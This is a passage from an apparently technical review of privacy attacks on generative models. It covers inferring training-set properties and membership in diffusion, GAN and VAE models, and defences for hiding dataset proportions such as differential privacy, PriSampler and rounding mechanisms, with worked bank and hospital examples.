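The softmax rescales each reference image's similarities so that they add up to 1. This makes a reference image stand out if it closely matches a few samples, but not if it looks a bit like everything. The second term makes a similar adjustment for the generated images. The observer measures how similar $g$ is to the unrelated images, fits a bell curve with mean $\mu_g$ and variance $\sigma_g^2$ to those similarities, and subtracts the height of the curve at $s_{ag}$, weighted by $\alpha$. This lowers the score of an ordinary match but barely changes the score of an exceptionally good one. The curve is just as low for an exceptionally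 poor match, so only the softmax term distinguishes good matches from poor ones at these extremes. Finally, the method adds up the $K$ largest values for each reference image, since only a few samples are likely to show traces of something so rare.

To decide how high a score has to be, the observer trains shadow models on data in which each property makes up 0.05% of the examples. The observer fits one bell curve to the scores of present properties and another to the scores of absent properties, then chooses the threshold that minimises the sum of the two error rates. Wang and colleagues found that the best threshold was similar for different models, so the observer doesn't need to know the target's architecture.

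### Results for objects, cars and faces

They tested two models from each family on three datasets. The AUC is the probability that a property present in the training set scores higher than one that was absent. The last two columns give ranges over all six models. The counting column shows results for an adaptation of Zhou and colleagues' method that scores each property by how many samples a classifier assigns to it.

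| Property | Diffusion, AUC | GANs, AUC | VAEs, AUC | Counting, AUC | Detected at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet class | 0.81, 0.98 | 0.94, 0.98 | 0.96, 0.96 | 0.67 to 0.82 | 27% to 54% |
| Model of car (CompCars) | 0.96, 0.97 | 0.96, 0.97 | 0.95, 0.96 | 0.66 to 0.87 | 17% to 89% |
| Person (CelebA-HQ) | 0.63, 0.64 | 0.64, 0.64 | 0.62, 0.63 | 0.53 to 0.59 | 2% to 4% |

The model family made little difference, which is surprising given how badly the VAE in Luo and colleagues' comparison distorted proportions. The two VAEs trained on cars had FIDs above 75, compared with about 10 to 13 for the diffusion models, but still scored 0.95 and 0.96. Poor images can evidently still contain traces of a car, and the test doesn't require the generator to produce that car at the right rate. Guided Diffusion, a diffusion model, had the weakest result on objects, at 0.81.

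The last column matters most to anyone who has to act on the answer. Suppose an observer tests 1,000 car models, ten of which are in the training set, and accepts false alarms on 1% of the rest. For the DDPM trained on cars, the test would find about nine of the ten and raise about ten false alarms. For the DDPM trained on faces, a test of 1,000 people, ten of them in the training set, would raise as many false alarms but find only 0.3 of the ten on average, so a positive result would almost always be wrong.

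The ImageNet figures probably overstate what random samples reveal. A model such as DiT takes a class label as input, and a user who can see the list of labels already knows which classes it trained on. In a separate test on bird species, the AUC was 0.95 for a version of Guided Diffusion that uses labels and 0.68 for one that doesn't. For dog breeds, it was about 0.67 for both versions. Still, at a false alarm rate of 1%, the test detected 22% of the bird species the unlabelled model had trained on, compared with 25% for the labelled model.

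Wang and colleagues suggest two reasons for the poor results on faces. The first is that people resemble each other more than car models do, but their own measurements hardly support this. The average distance between two properties was 9.94 for people and 10.30 for cars, compared with 13.09 for ImageNet classes. The second is that they used only three reference images per person. This is more convincing, because the AUC rose above 0.74 when they added photographs from social media, though it fell again when they added too many.

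### Is overfitting the cause?

Membership inference usually relies on overfitting, the gap between how a model performs on its training records and on new ones. More training data normally reduces this gap. Wang and colleagues trained models on between 5,000 and 30,000 faces and found that the AUC barely changed for GANs and VAEs. For DDPM it fell from 0.69 to 0.64, which they link to the model's tendency to copy small training sets. They conclude that overfitting is not the main cause and that enlarging the training set is not an effective defence.

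The conclusion is plausible, since a generator that can draw a particular car from new angles reveals that the car was in the training set, even if it hasn't memorised any photograph. But the experiment is weak evidence for it. It used faces, on which the attack barely works at any training set size. The larger training sets also contained more pictures of each person. A random sample of 5,000 images from a set of 30,000 keeps about a sixth of them, so someone with 12 photographs in the full set would have about two in the smallest. The extra photographs could make a person easier to detect while the larger dataset reduced overfitting, and the two effects might cancel out. Repeating the experiment on cars, with a fixed number of pictures of each, would be a better test.

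### The Stable Diffusion case study

Wang and colleagues also tried to detect which painters' work was in Stable Diffusion's training data. They masked a 384 by 384 pixel area of each 512 by 512 painting, had the model fill it in, and compared the result with the original. They counted a good match as evidence that the model had trained on that artist's work. They present the resulting AUC of 0.75 as proof that the method works on large models in real-world conditions, but the way they chose the artists undermines this claim.

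One study started with 195 artists from the WikiArt website and counted 100 of them as present in the training data because Stable Diffusion could closely imitate them when given their names. It then tested how well the model reproduced their style, which is nearly the same criterion it had used to choose them. The test left out what may be many artists whose work was in the training data but whom the model could not imitate. *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) found that simple prompts put only 20% of 372 prolific artists at risk of having their style copied.

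Artists whom a model can imitate also tend to be common in its training data. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, compared how often artists and public figures appeared in Stable Diffusion's training data with how well the model imitated them. Imitation improved sharply above a threshold of 112 to 241 images for artists and 234 to 527 for faces, depending on the group and the model version. These are tiny shares of a dataset with billions of images, but an artist with ten scraped paintings would still fall well below the threshold, so the results offer little evidence about the people for whom a test of presence in the data would be most useful.

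The absent artists are a bigger problem. Wang and colleagues could not be sure that any real painter was missing from LAION, so they created artificial styles by applying an oil-painting filter to ImageNet photographs and grouping the results. They were therefore comparing real paintings by the present artists with filtered photographs, and Stable Diffusion might fill in the two kinds of picture differently even if it had trained on neither.

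Liang and You (2024), in *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models*, documented the same flaw in tests of membership inference. In two common set-ups, the training images and the comparison images came from different collections. A simple classifier that didn't use the generator correctly identified 88% to 95% of the training images and 82% to 96% of the comparison images. When Liang and You drew both groups from the same source, the published attacks did much worse. A similar classifier could check the result here. If it can tell the paintings from the filtered photographs without using Stable Diffusion, the AUC of 0.75 is no evidence of what the model trained on.

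The main experiments are sounder because their absent cars, classes and people come from the same or closely related collections. Finding real artists or people who are absent from web data is difficult but may be possible. *Copyright Infringement Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Differential Privacy* (2025) introduces a benchmark that includes 100 people whose absence was checked with Have I Been Trained, a website for searching training datasets. However, searches by name can miss many images. Verma and colleagues found 172 images of the actor Thandiwe Newton under that spelling and another 12,177 under "Thandie Newton".

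### When the property is one person

Existence inference suggests that Domingo-Ferrer's exception for data about one or a few people should depend more on how many people share the inferred property than on how many are in the dataset. For example, CelebA-HQ contains 30,000 photographs, but the fact that it includes a photograph of Anna is still a fact about Anna.

Many cases fall in between. A model of car identifies nobody, while a painting style may point to one living artist, who would probably complain about money and credit. A rare disease in the records of a small town's clinic could point to a single family. As with membership inference, the harm also depends on the collection. Anna would be harmed more by being linked to a clinic's pictures of skin cancer patients than to a collection of celebrity photographs. She could object even under Dwork's test, because the answer depends on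 whether the clinic used her photographs.

The evidence so far suggests that this risk is small for faces when an observer has only samples, but an observer with the model's weights may do better. In *Identity-Focused Inference and Extraction Attacks on Diffusion Models*, Vora, Krishnan and colleagues (2024) cover parts of a face, such as the eyes or mouth, and measure how consistently the model reconstructs the face. They report 92% success at detecting whether a latent diffusion model's training data included any photograph of a given person. However, they split their data by photograph, so the same person could appear in both the training set and the held-out set. This makes it hard to know what result the test would give for someone with no photographs in the training set.

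Vora and colleagues describe their method as a way for people to hold model owners to account, not as an attack. But Anna's employer could run the same test with photographs from her social media page.

### Tests for rights holders

Since 2024, much of the related work has focused on photographers, picture agencies and artists who suspect that a company trained on their images. They usually know which images they published, so they can look for evidence that those images were in the training set, as well as for resemblance in the model's output. Evidence of membership is very weak for a single image. *CDI* (Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues, 2024) tested four existing attacks on eight diffusion models. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the best attack identified only 2.2% of training images on average.

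CDI therefore pools the evidence from a whole collection. The owner supplies published images that the model may have trained on and unpublished ones that it cannot have seen. A scoring model combines several measurements of how the generator handles each image, and a t-test checks whether the published images score higher on average. If the two groups' scores differ by $\delta$ standard deviations, the number of images needed in each group for a typical test to reach the 1% significance level is roughly

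$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{2.33}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

A difference of 0.1 requires about 1,100 images, and a difference of 0.4 requires about 70. In the experiments, the number of images needed ranged from 70, for a model trained on 80,000 photographs, to 6,000, for one trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million. Dubiński and colleagues found that larger training sets made detection harder, which is expected because the method relies on overfitting. Detection for a model trained on billions of images might require more pictures than most artists make in their lifetimes.

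CDI also needs the model's noise predictions or its weights. An image service doesn't normally provide either, so Dubiński and colleagues envision a trusted arbitrator running the test during a lawsuit. Their suggestion that an artist could use sketches as the unpublished images is risky, because sketches look different from finished works and the test might detect that difference, as in the Stable Diffusion case.

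*Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for unpublished images. The researchers used a different type of generator to paraphrase each suspect image, and the paraphrases served as examples the model had not trained on. At first, generation artefacts made the paraphrases too easy to tell apart from the suspect images, which inflated the errors. The researchers mostly fixed this by passing the suspect images through the same autoencoder, so that both groups had similar artefacts. This is another reason to distrust a comparison between real paintings and filtered photographs.

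Their method estimates what share of the collection the developer used by treating the suspect images' scores as a mixture of scores from used and unused images. On one large model, the average error was 5.8 percentage points. The method took 42.5 minutes on one graphics processor, whereas one based on shadow models would have needed over 1,500 hours. All five test models were trained on ImageNet, and only one was a diffusion model. The tests left out collections that the developer had not used at all, so an owner would first need a test like CDI to show that any of the images were used.

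An artist who can see only a model's output can use *ArtistAuditor* (Du, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) to test whether the model was fine-tuned on their work. The method trains a classifier to recognise the artist's style and applies it to images from the model. The AUC was above 0.937 on three text-to-image models. On one of them, accuracy fell by only 2.6% when the audit and the fine-tuning used different works, so the method can detect a style without the exact training images. But fine-tuning on a small set of one artist's pictures should leave a much stronger trace than including a few paintings among billions of images. When the fine-tuner had used a different captioning model, the false positive rate was as high as 13.3%, which is high for a test used to support an accusation of infringement.

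*What Lurks Within?* (2025) studies whether a fine-tuned model shared on a site such as CivitAI can generate a particular character, logo or celebrity. A positive result is useful to the site's moderators but doesn't show that the latest fine-tuning data included the character, because the original model may already have been able to generate it.

*Towards Black-Box Membership Inference Attack for Diffusion Models* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for whether an individual work was in the training set that needs only a service's image-variation feature. *Harnessing Frequency Spectrum Insights for Image Copyright Protection Against Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes that owners watermark their images before publishing them and later look for the mark in a model's output, but this doesn't work for images that are already online.

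## Hiding a dataset statistic and what it costs

An owner who wants to publish samples but keep a training proportion secret can add noise to the proportion or deliberately generate samples with a different one. Differential privacy (DP), the standard way of adding noise, is poorly suited to this because it aims to protect individual records while keeping statistics accurate. Changing the proportion hides it from an observer who only counts samples, but it makes the data less useful and can fail against someone who knows another statistic about the dataset.

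### Why differential privacy leaves proportions visible

A randomised procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $X_0$ and $X_1$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$P(M(X_0) \in S) \leq e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(X_1) \in S) + \delta.$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, changing one person's record can make an output at most 2.7 times as likely. A small positive $\delta$ allows rare exceptions.

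Suppose a bank has 10,000 customers, 3,000 of them men, and wants to publish the number of men. One customer changes this count by at most 1, so the bank can satisfy $\varepsilon$-differential privacy by adding noise from a Laplace distribution with scale $1/\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the noise moves the count by 1 on average and by more than 3 only 5% of the time. This hides any one customer's gender, but the share of men calculated from the noisy count is still almost exactly right, because a change of 1 in the count moves the share by only 0.01 percentage points.

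Adding noise to every record doesn't hide the share either. Suppose the bank switches each customer's recorded gender with a probability of 27%, a method called randomised response, which protects that column at $\varepsilon = 1$. The altered file will list about 41% of customers as men instead of 30%. An observer who knows the switching rate can recover the original share with the same formula that corrects a biased classifier. With 10,000 rows, this estimate has a standard error of about 1 percentage point.

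Lin and colleagues prove a similar result for averages. If an owner adds Gaussian noise to each value in a column, an observer's chance of guessing the column's mean to within any fixed tolerance approaches 100% as the dataset grows. The same is true of the difference between men's and women's average salaries, even if the owner adds separate noise to each gender and salary entry.

The definition also protects groups of records, but the protection weakens quickly as the group grows. For datasets that differ in $k$ records, $e^{\varepsilon}$ becomes $e^{k\varepsilon}$. To hide whether the bank has 3,000 or 4,000 men, $k$ must be 1,000. Keeping the overall factor at 2.7 then requires $\varepsilon = 0.001$, which raises the noise on a count to 1,000 rows, or 10 percentage points. Any other count the procedure publishes would get at least as much noise, so a count of a group of 80 customers would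 be mostly noise. A larger dataset wouldn't help, because the same 10-point gap would involve proportionally more records.

### A private diffusion model trained on faces

Training a generator with differential privacy disturbs the output far more than adding noise to one count does. The usual method limits how much each example can change the network's weights and adds noise at every training step. Hu and Pang tested whether this disturbance hides a proportion in the training data. They trained private diffusion models on CelebA faces, 30% of them men, using a method Dockhorn and colleagues published in 2022. The last row of the table shows an ordinary diffusion model, SMLD, for comparison.

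| Training faces | Privacy setting | FID | Inferred share of men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $\varepsilon = 10$ | 446.4 | 100.0% |
| 50,000 | $\varepsilon = 10$ | 121.6 | 44.0% |
| 50,000 | $\varepsilon = 50$ | 103.6 | 24.2% |
| 50,000 | None | 24.7 | 28.2% |

The privately trained models misled an observer only because their images were so degraded. With 1,000 training faces, the output was nearly meaningless, and the classifier labelled it all male. With 50,000, the samples had only the vague shape of a face at $\varepsilon = 10$ and were still distorted at $\varepsilon = 50$. The 44% could therefore reflect the classifier's guesses about blurred images as much as the mix of faces the model had learned.

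The figure was 14 points too high in one model and 6 points too low in the other, so an owner could not have chosen the false value in advance. The privacy settings were also weak. At $\varepsilon = 10$, one record can make an output up to 22,000 times as likely, and at $\varepsilon = 50$ the guarantee offers practically no protection. The comparison covers one private training method from 2022 and one model per setting, so this method's failure here doesn't establish how a newer one would do.

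### Balancing the training data or the samples

The owner can make the samples show a false proportion instead of adding noise. Hu and Pang aim for an equal split, which is 50% each for a property with two values and 20% each for one with five. They argue that this hides the true proportion and makes the released data fairer.

The owner can balance the training set before training. If 3,000 of a bank's 10,000 customers have low credit scores, the bank could keep those 3,000 and an equal number of the others, discarding 40% of its records. An observer who counts the generated samples then estimates the share in the balanced set, which isn't secret. Hu and Pang's DDPM generated 46.4% men after training on 50% men, which they count as a weakness of balancing. The 3.6-point error hardly matters for secrecy, because it came from the generator and carries no information about the owner's original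 records.

Balancing becomes impractical when a category is very rare. The Adult dataset has seven marital statuses, and the rarest, married to a member of the armed forces, covers only 0.06% of the rows. A training set with equal numbers of all seven could keep at most about 0.4% of the rows.

The owner can also train on everything and discard some samples before release. If 10% of the samples show men, the owner has to throw away eight ninths of the women, which is 80% of all samples, to reach an equal split. Publishing 10,000 balanced images would require generating 50,000. For $n$ independent yes-or-no properties with shares $p_1, \dots, p_n$, each below one half, Hu and Pang calculate that the owner discards at most

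$$1 - 2^n \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

of the samples. With two properties at 10% each, that is 96%.

The formula keeps equal numbers of every combination of properties. An owner who balances each property separately can discard 80% of the samples instead of 96%, but this creates a false relationship between the properties. Among the samples kept, 90% of those with one property would lack the other, compared with 50% if every combination were equally common.

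Hu and Pang reject discarding samples because diffusion models generate images slowly. This objection is much weaker for tables, which take little time to generate. It also doesn't apply to a generator that takes the property as an input, since the owner can request equal numbers of men and women. A less extreme target also reduces the waste. Raising a 10% group to 20% means discarding half the samples, instead of the four fifths needed to reach 50%.

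### PriSampler

PriSampler, Hu and Pang's own method, changes the proportion during sampling and needs no retraining. It generates a batch of images and saves a partly denoised version $x_t$ of each one. A property classifier labels the finished images, and each saved version gets the label of its finished image. A linear support vector machine, a simple classifier, then finds the plane that best separates the saved versions that became images of men from those that became images of women. The direction perpendicular to this plane is $\mathbf{h}$.

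To generate new images, PriSampler runs the sampler as far as step $t$ and then changes the partly denoised image to

$$x_t' = x_t + \alpha\,\mathbf{h}.$$

A positive $\alpha$ moves the image to the male side and a negative one to the female side. The remaining sampling steps then turn the altered image into a coherent face. Using each sign for half the images produces about equal numbers of men and women. The shift has to be large enough to determine the gender of the final face, so Hu and Pang tuned $\alpha$ and $t$ separately for different models and samplers.

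For a property with several values, PriSampler uses one plane per value and only the side of each plane that has that value. To control two properties at once, it makes their directions perpendicular by removing from the second any part that overlaps with the first. This lets the sampler change a face's age, for example, with less effect on its gender. The method is simpler for tables, because the property is already a column and needs no classifier. The shift happens at the last step, when the row is nearly complete.

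The method worked very well against counting. On faces, the inferred share of men was within 0.8 points of 50% on average, even when the training set had only 10% men. Controlling gender and age together was less accurate. For one DDPM trained on 30% men and 79% young people, the samples were 51% men and 57% young. Hu and Pang suggest that the two properties are entangled in images, so a flat boundary can't fully separate them. On tabular data, every protected property matched its target almost exactly.

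Hu and Pang measured how useful the synthetic tables remained by training a classifier on the synthetic rows and testing it on real ones. They report its F1 score, which combines the share of its positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives it finds.

| Table | Protected property | Original share | F1 without protection | F1 with protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Male | 67.05% | 79.58 | 79.18 |
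| Adult | Race, five groups | 85.34% white | 79.58 | 78.59 |
| Churn | Credit score under 600 | 30.19% | 75.75 | 75.12 |
| Churn | Under 30 | 16.75% | 75.75 | 69.33 |
| Churn | Gender and country | 54.47% male, 25.20% in Germany | 75.75 | 72.96 |
| Cardio | Smoker | 8.84% | 73.54 | 73.44 |

Most of the losses are small, but the loss from protecting age in Churn was 6.4 points. The size of the loss probably depends on how much the task relies on the altered column. If age helps predict which customers leave the bank, changing customers' ages without changing the rest of their records would weaken that link. The loss from protecting age in Adult was only 0.4 points, though, so an owner would need to measure the loss for each table and task.

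The effect on images was larger. With the PC sampler, DDPM's FID rose from 25 to 47 when the training set had 20% men, and from 26 to 40 when it had 30%. Protecting age as well raised the FID to 49. Hu and Pang explain that restricting the sampler to certain regions reduces variety. They also compared balanced samples with an unbalanced training set, so some of the increase would occur even if the generated faces were perfect. Comparing the samples with a balanced set of real faces would isolate the loss of quality.

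For models trained on 1,000 faces, PriSampler's images were still far better than the differentially private ones, with an FID of 40 compared with 446. But the two methods protect different things. PriSampler leaves the trained model unchanged and doesn't prevent it from reproducing someone's photograph. It may even expose people in rare categories more. For example, giving all seven marital statuses in the Adult dataset an equal share of the synthetic rows would make a seventh of those rows depend on about 30 real people.

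PriSampler protects the proportion only while the owner controls the sampling, because anyone with the model's weights can run an ordinary sampler and estimate the proportion from the samples.

### What an informed observer can recover

Hu and Pang argue that PriSampler limits even an observer who knows how it works, because it obscures the properties the observer would need. They did not test this experimentally. Their tests count only the protected properties, but an informed observer would also look at the unprotected ones.

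Suppose a bank's customers are 20% men, and 60% of the men and 20% of the women have a mortgage, so 28% of all customers have one. The bank balances its synthetic file by discarding women at random, which keeps the rate within each gender the same but raises the overall rate to 40%. To recover the true overall rate, a buyer has to weight men and women by their true shares, which the bank is hiding, and F1 scores don't measure this loss of information.

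The same arithmetic works in reverse. If $a$ is the mortgage rate among men in the file, $b$ the rate among women and $y$ the known rate in the real dataset, the real share of men is

$$r = \frac{y-b}{a-b}.$$

An observer who has read in the bank's annual report that 28% of its customers have a mortgage can calculate the proportion of men as $(0.28-0.20)/(0.60-0.20)$, or 20%. If the report had said 40%, the result would have been 50%, and balancing would have had nothing to hide. The calculation doesn't use the balanced proportion, so choosing a different false proportion wouldn't hide the true one.

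This is the same calculation as the classifier correction, with the mortgage as a poor detector of men. As before, any error in the known rate is multiplied by $1/(a-b)$, so a 1-point error in the mortgage rate becomes a 2.5-point error in the estimated share of men. If $a$ and $b$ were 30% and 28%, the factor would be 50 and the estimate would be useless. An observer who knows several totals could combine them to reduce the error.

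The method also works only if the release preserves the rates within each gender. Discarding samples at random within a gender preserves them, and balancing the training set should do so approximately, but PriSampler might not. If its shift raised the mortgage rate among women from 20% to 24%, the estimated share of men would fall from 20% to 11%.

In a table, the shift might change little besides the gender column. Men and women in the file would then have nearly the same mortgage rate, so the formula would fail and the file would be useless for comparing them. But the overall mortgage rate would still be 28%, its true value. If public surveys showed that about 60% of male bank customers and 20% of female ones have mortgages, an observer could still infer that the share of men was 20%, provided this bank's customers were typical.

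Other columns can reveal a changed value more directly. Adult has a column for family relationships with entries such as "husband" and "wife". If PriSampler changed a row's gender and left "husband" in place, an observer could count husbands and wives instead of using the gender column. Hu and Pang could have tested these attacks on the tables they already had by giving an observer the protected rows and one true total.

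An equal split also makes it obvious that the owner has altered the data, since few observers would believe that each of five racial groups makes up exactly 20% of a census table. The bank could block the calculation only by keeping its other totals secret or distorting the relationships between columns, and those relationships are often what a buyer wants.

### Guarantees for a named secret

A stronger defence would limit what an observer can learn from the whole release, whichever columns they use. Pufferfish, a framework that Kifer and Machanavajjhala published in 2014, adapts the differential privacy inequality for this purpose. The owner lists pairs of secrets that observers should not be able to tell apart, such as "30% of customers are men" and "40% of customers are men". The owner also lists the distributions that the data might plausibly have come from. For each pair $s_a, s_b$ and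 each distribution $\theta$ under which both are possible, the release must satisfy

$$P(M(X) \in S \mid s_a, \theta) \leq e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(X) \in S \mid s_b, \theta).$$

The framework is flexible, but someone has to decide what goes in the lists, and the guarantee may not hold for an observer whose knowledge the lists don't cover.

Attribute privacy, from the 2020 paper of that name by Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings, applies this idea to a statistic of a sensitive column or of the distribution behind it. Each pair now consists of two ranges for the statistic, so an owner might require the output to look much the same whether the share of men is between 20% and 30% or between 50% and 60%. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, an observer who initially thought the two ranges equally likely could become at most 73% sure of either.

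Hiding one statistic can destroy other information in the data. Lin and colleagues give the example of two bell curves with different means, where the mean is the secret. If their spreads also differ, making the two releases look alike destroys information about the spread, which was never secret, and can require an unlimited amount of noise. Attribute privacy reduces this problem by restricting which distributions have to look alike, but it was designed for publishing the answer to a query, and a whole file has many more columns and values to disguise. Distribution privacy, which hides the entire distribution, can add more noise than hiding the secret requires.

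### Rounding the secret

The summary statistic privacy of Lin and colleagues instead measures how likely an observer is to guess the secret. Let $\theta$ describe the real distribution, $g(\theta)$ the secret and $\theta'$ the released distribution. The privacy measure is

$$\Pi = \sup_{\hat g}\, P\big(|\hat g(\theta') - g(\theta)| \leq \tau\big),$$

the best chance that any guessing strategy $\hat g$ has of coming within a tolerance $\tau$ of the secret. Lower is better. The probability is an average over a prior, which describes how likely each possible $\theta$ was before the release. The observer knows the prior and the method but not any random numbers the owner used.

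They measure the cost as distortion, $\Delta$, the largest distance between real and released distributions that the method can produce. If the owner wants $\Pi$ to be at most $T$, they prove that

$$\Delta > \Big(\Big\lceil \frac{1}{T} \Big\rceil - 1\Big)\cdot 2\gamma\tau,$$

where $\lceil\;\rceil$ means rounding up and $\gamma$ converts a change in the secret into a distance between distributions. For a proportion, with distance measured as total variation, Lin and colleagues show that $2\gamma$ is at least 1.

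If the bank wants an observer to have at most a 20% chance of guessing its share of men to within 2 points, the distortion must exceed $(5-1) \times 2$, or 8 percentage points. Each release must be consistent with a range of true shares. If we divide that range into slots 4 points wide and have a different observer guess the middle of each slot, one of them must be right. None may be right more than 20% of the time, so there must be at least five slots. The range is therefore wider than 16 points, and any single published share is more than 8 points from the furthest value in it.

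Their quantization mechanism nearly reaches this limit by rounding. The bank divides the possible shares into bins 20 points wide and publishes the middle of the bin that contains the true share. If 33% of its customers are men, it publishes data with 30% men, as it would for any share from 20% up to 40%. If every share was equally likely beforehand, an observer's best guess covers 4 of the bin's 20 points, so it is right 20% of the time. The distortion is at most 10 points, compared with the theoretical minimum of 8.

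The bank could apply this to its synthetic file by discarding a few of the men's rows. Lowering their share from 33% to 30% would remove about 4% of all rows, while an equal split would remove 34%. A 30% share also looks more plausible than an equal split and distorts a buyer's totals less. If the true share were 39%, the bank would have to discard about 13% of the rows to reach 30%.

Properties with more than two values have weaker guarantees. The mechanism takes the change equally from the other categories, and a rare category can reach zero, which gives the observer extra information. With five categories and the same bins, Lin and colleagues' formula guarantees only that the observer's chance of success is below 39%.

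Rounding can leave other useful facts intact. In one of their examples, an employer wants to hide average salaries but let researchers compare employees aged 40 and under with older ones. Shifting every salary by the same amount moves the mean to the middle of its bin and preserves the difference between the age groups exactly.

Lin and colleagues also tested the rounding mechanism on real data. They hid the average traffic of 117,277 Wikipedia pages and the 95th percentile of network traffic from AT&T customers. Such statistics could reveal the size of a business and the capacity of a network. Rounding generally gave better trade-offs between privacy and distortion than methods based on differential, attribute or distribution privacy. For the Wikipedia average, rounding matched the theoretical limit. However, Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the other methods offer different guarantees.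 Each test also altered only a single column of numbers, so the results don't show how well rounding works on samples from a GAN or diffusion model.

The guarantee also depends on what the observer already knows. Lin and colleagues prove that no method can keep $\Pi$ below 100% for every possible prior, since someone who already knows the secret will always guess it correctly. Knowing a related total can be almost as damaging. If 33% of the bank's customers are men and the earlier mortgage rates apply, 33.2% of all customers have a mortgage. The rounded file shows 30% men but keeps the mortgage rate for each sex, so an observer who also knows the 33.2% figure can work out the true 33%. The 20% limit applies to an observer without such knowledge.

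Repeated releases cause a similar problem. Suppose the bank first uses a bin from 20% to 40% and later publishes the same data with a bin from 30% to 50%. An observer who compares the files learns that the share is between 30% and 40%, which doubles the chance of a correct guess to 40%. Using the same bins every time prevents this if the data don't change, but Lin and colleagues have no general rule for limiting what several releases reveal together.

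### Several secrets and unknown priors

Owners often have more than one statistic to hide. *Guarding Multiple Secrets* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) extends summary statistic privacy to this case with three definitions of failure. Under union privacy, the owner fails if the observer guesses any one of the secrets, while under intersection privacy the observer must guess all of them. Under group privacy, which lies between the two, the owner fails if the observer guesses every secret in at least one group.

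A bank might need union privacy if its share of risky borrowers and its average deposit are each sensitive. A drug company that publishes its purchases might need only intersection privacy, because a competitor who learns the average amount of one ingredient still doesn't have the formula.

The choice of privacy definition makes a large difference to the minimum distortion. For one secret and a 20% limit, the factor that multiplies the tolerance and $2\gamma$ is 4. For two secrets with equal tolerances, Wang and colleagues' formulas give a factor of 9 under union privacy and about 1.2 under intersection privacy. These factors alone don't determine the distortion, because $\gamma$ also changes with the definition, but it follows from them that the bound for union privacy is never smaller than the bound for intersection privacy. Union privacy also covers an observer who gets several guesses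 at one secret.

Wang, Lin and Fanti (2024), in *Statistic Maximal Leakage*, address the dependence on a prior. They measure how much a release improves the observer's chance of guessing the secret:

$$\sup_{\text{priors},\,\hat G}\; \log \frac{P(\hat G = G)}{\max_g P(G = g)}.$$

Here $G$ is the secret and $\hat G$ is the observer's guess after seeing the release. The denominator is the chance of a correct guess without the release. Taking the worst case over all priors means the owner doesn't have to know what the observer believes. Someone who already knows the secret no longer breaks the guarantee, because the release can't improve their chance of guessing correctly.

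In the bank example, the five bins allow only five possible releases, so a release can multiply the observer's chance of a correct guess by at most five. This matches the earlier calculation, in which the chance of guessing within 2 points rose from about 4% to 20%. The guarantee is weaker for an observer who starts with a 20% chance, because a fivefold increase could make the guess certain. The guarantee covers the mortgage attack if the prior includes the observer's other knowledge, but that knowledge may give the observer a good chance of guessing the secret before seeing the file.

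The measure also composes, so the owner can limit the total leak from several releases. Processing a released file without using the original data can't increase the leak. Attribute and distribution privacy have these properties too, but Wang and colleagues note that their worst-case measure of distortion can reach its maximum of 1 with the mechanisms proposed for those frameworks.

The exact leak is computationally hard to calculate in general, but feasible to calculate for methods without randomness, such as rounding. For a table with one secret marginal, Wang and colleagues found that rounding preserved more of the data than randomised response at practical privacy levels. In a test on a real table, it also did less damage than mechanisms designed for attribute privacy or for hiding every possible secret.

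## Deciding whether and how to release synthetic data

Before releasing synthetic data, an owner has to work out which statistics the recipient needs, which must stay secret, and what outsiders already know. A secret statistic is easy to protect if the recipient doesn't need it and nobody can calculate it from the rest of the release. If the recipient does need it, any accurate release discloses it.

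### A hospital group's case mix

Suppose a hospital group wants to send synthetic records, based on 40,000 admissions, to a software company that predicts which patients will need to come back within a month. The group considers its case mix (the share of admissions for each kind of treatment) commercially sensitive. Joint replacements make up 18% of its admissions, compared with 8% nationally, and it doesn't want rivals to find out.

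The company may not need realistic records at first. University College London Hospitals describes a first synthetic release that contained only the structure of its data, such as which items it records and how they are connected. Nothing in the release came from patients, so it could not reveal any proportion. It still let outside reviewers start checking analysis code. The reviewers then wanted to know how COVID outcomes varied by age and ethnicity, which required either safely anonymised records or more realistic synthetic ones.

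The software company also needs realistic records to train its predictor, so the hospital group lists the relevant statistics:

| Statistic | Does the company need it? | Is it secret? | What is public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients over 60 | Yes | No | 42.2%, in the annual report |
| How age and treatment affect readmission | Yes | No | Nothing |
| Share of joint replacements | No | Yes | The national figure, 8% |
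| Share of patients who pay privately | No | Yes | Nothing |

The group can leave out the payment column, provided that no other column, such as room type, gives the same information away. Joint replacements are harder to hide, because the company needs the treatment column. The group could discard some of those rows until the file shows the national 8%. But suppose 75% of joint replacement patients are over 60, compared with 35% of other patients, and the file preserves both figures. Anyone with the annual report can then calculate the true share as

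$$r = \frac{0.422 - 0.35}{0.75 - 0.35} = 0.18.$$

This is the calculation that exposed the bank's share of men, and it works whatever false share the file shows.

The group could avoid the problem by releasing less data. If the company agreed to study only joint replacements, a rival could not work out the case mix from the file and would not have the other patients' ages needed to complete the calculation. Removing age would also work, but it would probably make the predictions worse.

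By contrast, a company planning how many operating theatres the group needs would need to know the share of joint replacements. No synthetic file could both give the company an accurate figure and keep that figure secret from it. The group would have to disclose the share under a contract, run the company's software on the group's own computers and release only the results it approves, or refuse the request.

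### A fixed file, query access or released weights

Companies that sell synthetic data used to produce one dataset and then discard the generator. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026), in *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation*, date this practice to between 2018 and 2022. Newer products let customers query the model, generate unlimited data and request particular kinds of record. For someone trying to infer a dataset statistic, the three forms of release differ as follows:

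| Form of release | What a recipient can learn | What the owner still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed file | Proportions and relationships, with a sampling error that depends on the number of rows | The rows and columns, until release |
| Query access | The same with almost no sampling error, plus details of small groups | The number and type of requests, and any changes to the output |
| Weights | All of this, plus any proportions stored in the model | Almost nothing |

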